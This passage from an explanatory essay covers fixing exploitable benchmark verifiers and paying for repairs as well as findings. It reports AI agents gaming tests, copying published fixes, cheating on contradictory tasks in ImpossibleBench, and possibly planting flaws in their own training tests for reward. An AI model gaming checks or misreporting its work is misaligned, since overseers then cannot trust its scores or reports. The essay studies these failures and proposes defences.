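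Rajan also found two faults in the audit's own software. One script used a file of exploits that a later run had overwritten, so 19 of its 20 exploits differed from the ones Rajan had confirmed. Another script ran the tests even when only part of a fix could be applied. Neither produced an error message. Checking software should stop when a step fails, because a test of the wrong program can look like a success.

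Later repairs went much better. Rajan examined solutions from a public data set that researchers had used to train a coding model, and identified 324 wrong fixes that had passed their tests. For 290 of them (90%), an AI model wrote a test that the reference solution passes and the wrong fix fails. None of its tests for the other 34 met both conditions. AI models alone decided which fixes were wrong.

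Each of those 290 tests passes the two basic checks of a repair, but may still miss a different exploit or reject a correct solution. On another benchmark, DeepSWE, Rajan wrote tests to reject 12 wrong solutions to eight tasks, then ran them on all 437 passing solutions to those tasks. The tests rejected those 12 and 19 others. Until someone reviews the 19, it is unclear whether the tests caught more wrong solutions or rejected correct ones.

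### Flaws that survived a large repair

The coding benchmark SWE-bench Pro needed a much larger repair. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) repaired 391 of its 731 tasks and discarded 89. The work took 23 engineers 404 hours. Many of the tasks had been failing correct solutions. One test, for example, required an application's name without its ".app" ending, but the instructions did not include this requirement.

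In such cases, the engineers corrected the instructions and left the tests unchanged. A second engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor the reference solution, then wrote a solution from the new instructions. The team kept the change only if that solution passed the tests. This is a better check than rerunning the reference solution because it shows that someone can succeed from the instructions alone.

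Dan and colleagues also blocked access to published solutions, which one model had copied on 351 of the tasks it solved. With access blocked, it solved only 237 of those tasks. Grading now runs in a fresh environment, so changes an agent makes outside its submitted code do not affect the result.

After all this, Rajan attacked 100 of the 642 remaining tasks and found that 23 still accepted a wrong solution. One of these solutions added a security option that blocked only the two inputs in the tests. Another 35 tasks accepted solutions that Rajan's checks could not classify as right or wrong. If the sample is representative, the 23 confirmed cases imply that this attacker could hack about 16% to 32% of the benchmark.

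The repair process explains why such flaws survived. Dan and colleagues confirmed that every reference solution passes and that an empty submission fails, but an empty submission is about the weakest exploit possible. The second engineers' solutions could not expose weak tests either, since an honest solution passes whether the tests are weak or strong. When the team found a task with weak tests, it usually discarded the task because the engineers did not write new tests. Rajan has since produced verified tests for all 23 hackable tasks.

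A hackable task does not necessarily inflate an agent's score, because the agent may solve it honestly. Estimates of how many passing solutions are wrong vary widely. Yao and colleagues rejected 34.4% of 4,487 passing solutions across five benchmarks, including 43.5% of those on DeepSWE. Rajan checked 1,344 passing solutions from DeepSWE's public results and confirmed that only 12 (0.9%) were wrong.

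The two studies covered different models and runs, but much of the gap may come from their standards of proof. Running code can show that two programs give different answers, but someone still has to decide whether the difference matters. In Rajan's sample, 542 solutions (40%) gave a different answer from the reference on something the instructions covered, but only 12 of these were judged wrong in all three of the AI reviews that followed.

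### Is repair an endless race?

*The Verification Horizon* (2026), by the Qwen team, argues that no fixed reward can remain effective as models improve, because a stronger model always finds new gaps between the verifier and what people want. It says developers must therefore keep improving the verifier alongside the model. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) warns that weaknesses that are harmless at first can become exploitable as agents improve.

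The Qwen team tested a monitor that penalised a coding model during training for shortcuts such as looking up the published fix. As training went on, an AI reviewer looked for new shortcuts and added them to the monitor's list. Compared with training without a monitor, the share of runs that passed and used a listed shortcut fell from 28.57% to 0.56%, averaged over three benchmarks, while the share that passed without using one rose from 40.22% to 60.53%.

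These are large improvements, but the same monitor applied the penalties and produced the measurements. A model that had learned shortcuts missing from the monitor's list would look equally good. The experiment also did not compare this monitor with one whose list was fixed, so it does not show how much the updates helped.

The theoretical case for an endless race is weaker than the paper suggests. The paper cites Skalse and colleagues to support the claim that reward hacking is inevitable, but they proved less than that. It also cites Rice's theorem, which implies that no single procedure can correctly answer a non-trivial question about the behaviour of every program. This rules out a perfect verifier for all programs, but people can still prove that a particular program is correct, and they can still close a particular gaming channel.

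The experiments partly support both sides. The stronger attacker in Rajan's audit hacked more than twice as many tasks, and Opus 5 still beat most of the repaired Terminal Bench verifiers when it could read their code. But a weaker model had made the repairs that cut Opus 5's success rate. Separate grading also blocked a class of exploits at once, so defenders do not always have to find and fix them one by one.

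Wrong solutions to the same task often share a fault, so a test that catches one can catch others. Yao and colleagues tried a cheaper method that examines a random sample of solutions closely and runs the resulting tests on the rest. On three benchmarks, it found 72.4% as many wrong solutions as examining every one closely, at 15.4% of the cost.

A sensible policy is to keep every known exploit and honest solution, rerun them after each change, and commission new attacks whenever a much stronger model appears. Attacks will miss some flaws, so it also helps to corrupt the reference solution's output in known ways and check that the verifier rejects it. Rajan did this with 40 scientific tasks, and the verifiers for five of them accepted clearly wrong output. An AI attacker had completed attempts on four of those five tasks without exploiting any.

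Changing a verifier frequently is also risky, because an update can make it worse. The Qwen team rewrote the instructions for an AI evaluator several times and measured how often it picked the best of up to four programs. The rate rose from 57.9% with the first revision to 67.4% with the fourth, then fell to 59.6% with the fifth, which added more detailed rules.

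## Escalation, and paying for repairs as well as findings

Whoever finds a fault in a metric can often patch it, but some faults need a decision from someone with more authority. A team should escalate a fault in any of these situations:

- People disagree about the objective. In Texarkana, no change to the test could have settled how far contractors might drill pupils on similar questions.
- The harm is serious. If an agent is deleting customers' data to raise its score, someone has to stop it before a repair is ready.
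- Repairs keep failing, or no repair is possible.
- The person responsible for the metric gains from the faulty score. Ambulance chief executives could lose their jobs over a poor rating, so they were badly placed to judge their own services' response times.

### A worked escalation rule

Suppose a company uses the visible pass rate to decide which version of its coding agent to release. It could adopt this rule:

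| Part | Rule |
|---|---|
| Trigger | Two failed repairs of one exploit, any lost data, a dispute about the specification, or a test maintainer whose bonus depends on the score |
| Owner | The head of quality, whose pay does not depend on the score, or a named deputy |
| Deadline | The owner replies within one working day and decides within five |
| Interim use | Developers may use the tests to find bugs, but nobody may use the score to train agents, choose a release or award a bonus |
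| Reopening | The score returns to use once a repair passes its checks and someone who did not write it confirms the result. The case reopens if the exploit or a close variant works again |

The interim restriction starts when the trigger is met and stays in force if the owner misses the deadline. Otherwise, anyone who gained from the faulty score could keep it in use by delaying the decision. If a release cannot wait, the owner can base the release decision on held-out tests and a manual review.

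This caution wastes time when the alarm is false. In the earlier example of a detector for rare gaming, only 27% of flags were correct. If a pause loses the team two days of work, acting on such a flag is worthwhile only if a real fault would waste more than 2 / 0.27, or about 7.4 days. For smaller faults, the team should read the transcript before restricting the metric.

### Letting a model stop

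An AI agent may be the first to notice that a test is wrong. To study what agents do next, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) altered the tests in two coding benchmarks to contradict the written instructions in *ImpossibleBench*. In some cases they changed one expected answer to a wrong one, such as requiring a program to classify 7 as not prime. In others they kept the correct test and added a second one that contradicted it. They told agents to follow the instructions, and to stop and explain if a test was flawed, so they counted any pass as cheating.

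GPT-5 still cheated on 54% of the contradictory tasks from real software projects. The researchers then let agents end the run immediately by submitting a short request for human help. GPT-5's cheating rate fell to 9%, and o3's fell from 49% to 12%. Claude Opus 4.1's rate changed much less.

The original instructions had already told the models to stop, but the system kept returning failed programs for another attempt. These repeated attempts probably explain only part of the cheating, since allowing them raised the average rate across all models from 33% to 38%. Giving the OpenAI models a recognised way to stop seems to have made a further difference.

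The option slightly reduced success on the original, solvable tasks. Even a small loss matters, because solvable tasks normally far outnumber impossible ones. The models tested date from 2025, so developers should retest the option on the models they use now.

### Rewarding an honest report

A model that has already cheated can still report it. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to write a *confession* after its main answer. The confession lists the instructions the answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes any uncertainties. A separate reward model scores the confession for honesty only, and this score never affects the reward for the main answer. A model that cheats therefore keeps any reward it gained by cheating and receives more for admitting it.

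The reward model for confessions can make mistakes too, but *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) argues that honesty can still be the easiest way to satisfy it. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a programming task and a 50% chance of fooling the tests. Cheating earns more reward on the main task. But if lying in the confession also has a 50% chance of success, and the model has a better than 50% chance of proving that it cheated, an honest confession earns more.

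They tested this with a weak judge that was bad at counting words. The model had to write sentences of specified lengths, and it learned to label them "(12)" or "(18)" whatever their real length. As training continued, the judge missed more of these failures in the main answers. The same judge graded the confessions, yet they became more accurate, and eventually the model admitted nearly all the failures.

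Across OpenAI's tests, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess in an average of 4.4% of all answers, including those where it followed its instructions. At that rate, a model that misbehaved in half of its answers would have failed to confess about 9% of its misbehaviour, while one that misbehaved in a tenth would have failed to confess 44%.

OpenAI found that most missed confessions came from genuine confusion, and it describes the method as a small-scale proof of concept. A confession also reports bad behaviour without preventing it. The hardest case is a report of no problems, because checking it can be as difficult as checking the original answer.

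### Reporting and patching the training tests

Some researchers propose using such reports to repair the training environment, meaning the tasks and tests that produce a model's reward. Unlike inoculation prompting, this proposal would reward the model for helping to remove the fault. One version would work as follows:

1. The model finishes its task and learns its score.
2. If it knows of an exploit, it submits instructions for using it, and possibly a patch.
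3. The developers give the instructions to a weaker model. If that model's score rises sharply on randomly chosen tasks, without better work, the exploit is real.
4. They apply the patch and ask the first model to try the exploit again. Honest solutions must still pass.
5. They reward the report, but not the earlier attempt at the task.

Rewarding the earlier attempt would reinforce the exploit, while penalising it could teach the model to hide exploits. Developers could discard the attempt instead, but a model that expects this has less reason to do the task well. They would also first have to train the model to make reports, since reinforcement learning can strengthen only behaviour that sometimes occurs.

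Nobody has yet published a test of the full scheme. Training runs many attempts in parallel, so thousands of reports could arrive before anyone fixes the first fault. If an AI judge decides which reports are valid, the model may learn to fool it. The training could also make the model better at finding exploits, which a dishonest user might then request. Developers could add environments they believe to be secure and check whether the model reports false exploits there.

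### When giving no answer becomes the exploit

A model that has the option to stop can use it to game its metric. Sahoo and Shenk trained their legal-reasoning model on a reward for citations, legal jargon and length that gave no credit for correct answers. On 320 yes-or-no questions, accuracy fell from 50% to 7.2%, mostly because the share of responses with a properly formatted answer fell from 90% to 10.9%. Among the roughly 35 questions the model did answer, accuracy was 65.7%, compared with 55.6% before training, but that sample is too small to show an improvement.

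Sahoo and Shenk prove that never answering is an optimal strategy under such a reward if leaving out the answer doesn't reduce the rewarded features. The proof doesn't show that the model learned to avoid answering. The reward favoured long responses, and the system cut every response off at 256 tokens (words or parts of words). Responses averaged about 250 tokens in the second half of training, and the answer was supposed to come last, so the cut-off may have removed it from many of them. Repeating the evaluation with a higher limit would help distinguish the two explanations.

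Either way, a reward for stopping has to depend on whether stopping was right. Suppose a pass earns 1 point. The agent has a 50% chance of solving a sound task and an 80% chance of exploiting a broken one. If it thinks a task is 90% likely to be broken, attempting the task earns an average of

0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.77.

Suppose a flag earns 1 point only when the task really is broken. If the task is 90% likely to be broken, a flag earns 0.9 on average, so flagging is better than attempting the task. If the task is only 10% likely to be broken, an attempt earns 0.53 on average and a flag 0.1, so the agent should attempt it. But if every flag earned 0.6 without a check, the agent would score higher by flagging this task too, even though it is probably sound.

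### What higher bounties bought

Software companies have long paid outsiders *bug bounties* for reporting *vulnerabilities*, which are flaws an attacker could use. In July 2024 Google raised the maximum bounty for its most sensitive systems from $31,337 to $101,010 but left its lowest tier unchanged. *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025) compares the 18 months before the increase with the six months from July, and also examines two Google programmes whose rewards had not changed.

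The main programme received about 13 more valid vulnerabilities a month, a rise of 37%. However, a stricter test for a sudden jump in July gave an estimate of 10, with a 95% interval from −8 to 28, so it is unclear whether the bounties raised the total. The evidence is stronger for the most sensitive systems, where the same test found a jump of 2.3 a month (*p* = 0.028). The two comparison programmes showed no significant change in any category.

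The response also varied by type of report. Reports that Google's reviewers marked as exceptional more than tripled, from 1.5 to 4.7 a month, while the average payment for them rose by 157%. Reports of high or critical severity rose by only 55%, although the average payment for them rose by 230%.

Experienced researchers found a larger share of the most valuable flaws after the increase. The number of newcomers hardly changed, but they included a small, unusually productive group. Some may have moved from other companies' programmes, in which case those companies lost part of what Google gained. The study measured only findings, so it does not show whether Google fixed more flaws or fixed them sooner.

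### When findings outrun repairs

By 2026 AI had made reports much easier to produce, and several bug bounties closed or paused. The curl project, which makes a widely used tool for transferring data, ended its bounty on 31 January. daniel.haxx.se's *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026) calls the decision an attempt to reduce "terror reporting". According to Privacy Guides' *HackerOne Pauses Internet Bug Bounty* (2026), Google stopped accepting AI reports in March.

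Until it paused payouts, the Internet Bug Bounty awarded 80% of the money for finding flaws in shared open-source software and 20% for fixing them. Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research* quotes HackerOne, the bounty platform that runs the programme, as saying that AI had changed the balance between findings and the capacity to fix them. Node.js' *Security Bug Bounty Program Paused Due to Loss of Funding* explains that the pause also ended the outside funding for the Node.js bounty.

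Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro (2026), in *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?*, separate the cost of generating possible vulnerabilities from the costs of checking and fixing them. If C_G is the cost of generating *N* reports, C_V the cost of checking them and π the share that are valid, then each confirmed finding costs

(C_G + C_V) / (*N*π).

Suppose an AI system produces 1,000 reports for $1 each, an engineer spends half an hour checking each one at $100 an hour, and 5% are valid. The 50 confirmed findings cost $51,000, or $1,020 each. Making the reports free would save only $20 per finding. If half the reports were valid, each finding would cost $102, but the project would have 500 flaws to fix, which would take 5,000 hours at ten hours each.

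Invalid reports and too many valid ones therefore need different remedies. *Banishing Misaligned Incentives for Validating Reports in Bug-Bounty Platforms*, by Laszka, Zhao and Grossklags, shows why bounties attract invalid reports. If finders earn money for each valid report and lose nothing for an invalid one, checking a report takes time and adds nothing to their income. HackerOne once found that 54% of reports were invalid. After it let organisations limit the number of reports and exclude finders with poor records, the share fell to about 25%. Strict limits can also exclude people who would have found real flaws, so Laszka and colleagues propose rewarding accuracy directly. But more accurate reports do not give a project more time to write repairs.

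### Paying for the patch

The 2025 version of Google's *Patch Rewards Program Rules* offered developers $100 to $15,000 for improving the security of open-source software. The project's maintainers had to accept the change, and it had to stay in place for a month. Google discouraged more than three submissions a month and favoured changes that prevent a whole class of flaws over fixes for single bugs. Google's panel could also share the payment with the maintainers if the patch had required a lot of their work.

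The US defence research agency DARPA tried a different approach in its AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC), awarding more points for repairs than for findings. In the August 2025 final, seven teams' AI systems searched real software, most of it with planted vulnerabilities, and tried to repair what they found. Under AIxCC's scoring guide (2025), an input that proves a vulnerability exists earns up to 2 points, a patch earns up to 6, and correctly linking the two earns up to 4 more. A fast, complete repair could earn 12 points, six times as much as the finding alone. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, explain that the organisers based these weights on how much each result helps developers.

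The scoring also penalised guesses. If *r* is the share of accurate submissions, the organisers multiplied the score for each software challenge by

1 − (1 − *r*)⁴.

A team lost almost nothing at 90% accuracy, about 6% of its score at 50%, and 66% at 10%. Occasional mistakes therefore had little effect on a team's score, while flooding the organisers with guesses reduced it sharply.

According to DARPA, the systems found 54 of the 63 planted vulnerabilities and patched 43 of them, and also found 18 real flaws. These results show that automated repair was feasible, but not that the higher reward for patches led to more patches, because no comparison group competed under different scoring.

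### Why diagnosis still deserves payment

Some people who can find a fault cannot repair it. An ambulance dispatcher may know that colleagues alter recorded response times but have no control over the records system. *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (2023) found that outsiders submitted 12,221 of the 25,358 valid reports on Google's Chromium browser. Paying only for patches would have discouraged many of them.

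Having a variety of finders also helps. Laszka and colleagues describe an experiment in which 30 people reviewed a small web application with seven vulnerabilities. Nobody found all seven alone, but a random half of the group had about a 95% chance of finding them all together.

Paying for diagnosis also helps keep finders independent of maintainers. Google pays for a patch only if the project's maintainers accept it, which is a sensible check on quality. But maintainers may not want to admit that a metric they designed is faulty, and a finder who is paid only with their approval may avoid criticising them.

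Diagnosis is also faster than repair. If reporting a problem takes an hour and repairing it takes a week, a prompt report lets the owner stop using the score for important decisions during that week. Payment for a finding should therefore depend on whether someone else can reproduce it, and should not wait for a repair.

The reverse problem arises when repairers have to find the faults they fix. In the AIxCC semifinal, teams could submit patches only for vulnerabilities they had found themselves. Zhang and colleagues report that this disadvantaged systems that were good at repair but poor at discovery. For the final, the organisers accepted patches without a matching discovery.

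### How much a repair has to pay

Suppose ten hours of work yield either ten valid reports or two good repairs. If a report pays *B* and a repair pays *R*, repairing earns more only when

2*R* > 10*B*, or *R* > 5*B*.

If a report pays $100, a repair has to pay more than $500. Doubling both payments doesn't make repair relatively more attractive, because the ratio stays the same. Raising only the bounty for reports, as Google did in 2024, makes repair relatively less attractive to anyone who can do both.

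If each repair also includes a new finding that earns its own bounty, the repairer earns 2(*R* + *B*), so the threshold for the extra payment falls to 4*B*. If only 80% of repairs qualify for payment, the original threshold rises to 5 / 0.8, or 6.25 times the bounty. If AI doubles the number of reports someone can produce in ten hours but does not speed up repairs, the original threshold rises to ten times the bounty. An organisation should therefore review the ratio of repair payment to bounty as tools improve.

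Under AIxCC's scoring, repair would earn more than finding alone only with the points for linking each patch to its finding. In ten hours, a team could make ten findings for up to 20 points, or make two findings and patch them for 16. Linking both patches to their findings would raise the 16 to 24.

These calculations show what would attract a person who cares only about money, not how much repair an organisation needs. If engineers already fix every confirmed fault within a day, a higher repair payment wastes money and may draw people away from finding new faults.

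### Cosmetic patches and delayed payment

A *cosmetic patch* hides the evidence of a fault without fixing the fault. Team Atlanta, which won AIxCC, gives the example of surrounding a Java program with code that catches every error, so the program no longer crashes on the input that exposed the fault. The competition's organisers also banned fixes such as removing every instruction that frees memory to stop a program from freeing the same memory twice.

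AIxCC therefore checked each patch against the organisers' and every team's proofs of the same vulnerability, and ran tests of normal functions. *AIxCC finals* (2025), by the finalist Trail of Bits, points out that a team could use its proofs to defeat rivals' patches and lower their accuracy scores. This gave rivals a reason to look for weaknesses that a patch's author might have ignored.

Delayed payment can help too. Suppose a repair pays $700, a report $100, and a cosmetic patch takes only an hour. Independent attackers defeat half of the surviving cosmetic patches each month but only 5% of the good ones. After three months, 12.5% of the cosmetic patches and 86% of the good ones remain. Ten hours of work then earn these average amounts:

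| Work done | $700 at once | $200 at once, $500 after three months | $700 after three months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten reports | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Two good repairs | $1,400 | $1,257 | $1,200 |
| Ten cosmetic patches | $7,000 | $2,625 | $875 |

Even a modest payment at the start makes cosmetic patches the most profitable choice. Good repairs become the most profitable if the whole amount is paid later. An initial check that rejected 90% of cosmetic patches and no good repairs would also work, because ten cosmetic patches would then earn only $700 even with immediate payment.

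Delaying payment for a patch achieves little unless someone tries to break the patch in the meantime. Google's one-month wait shows that maintainers have kept a change, but they may not have examined it again. Delay also deters people who cannot afford to wait, which is another reason to pay for reports promptly.

### Planted faults and hidden findings

Anyone who can edit a metric or program could plant a fault and later collect the reward for repairing it. Google's patch rules allow core developers to claim for work on their own projects, so its panel would have to notice when a claimant had also introduced the flaw. AIxCC avoided this problem because its organisers planted the faults, but ordinary projects don't have that protection.

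A project can keep a record of every change and refuse to pay people for repairing faults they introduced. Developers who made honest mistakes would also lose the reward, but they can still repair those mistakes as part of their normal work. Two people can evade the rule if one plants a fault and the other repairs it. If investigators catch 20% of these schemes, the pair keeps an average of 0.8 × $700 = $560 per fault. A penalty would have to exceed $2,800 to remove the expected profit, so better detection is usually more practical than larger fines.

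A high repair payment also gives finders a reason to hide a fault until they have a patch, so that nobody else can claim the repair, while everyone continues to rely on the faulty score. Paying for the report as soon as it arrives weakens this incentive, and so does giving the finder first claim on the repair for a few days. AIxCC steadily reduced the points for a finding or patch, from full value at the start of each challenge to half at the end. An organisation can reduce payments for late reports in a similar way and still delay the payment for repairs.

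Separating the roles makes several of these schemes harder. The finder documents the fault, another person or team writes the repair, and a third checks it for a fee that doesn't depend on the verdict. The finder may also write the repair, but should never approve it. In a small team, an outsider can check the repair.

The same separation matters for an AI agent that can edit its own training tests, because it could insert a flaw and later earn a reward for reporting it. Developers can prevent this by denying the agent access to the tests and applying its proposed patches themselves. A second copy of the same model is a poor independent checker, since it may share the first copy's blind spots. The reward should therefore depend mainly on how the exploit and the honest solutions perform when run against the patched tests.
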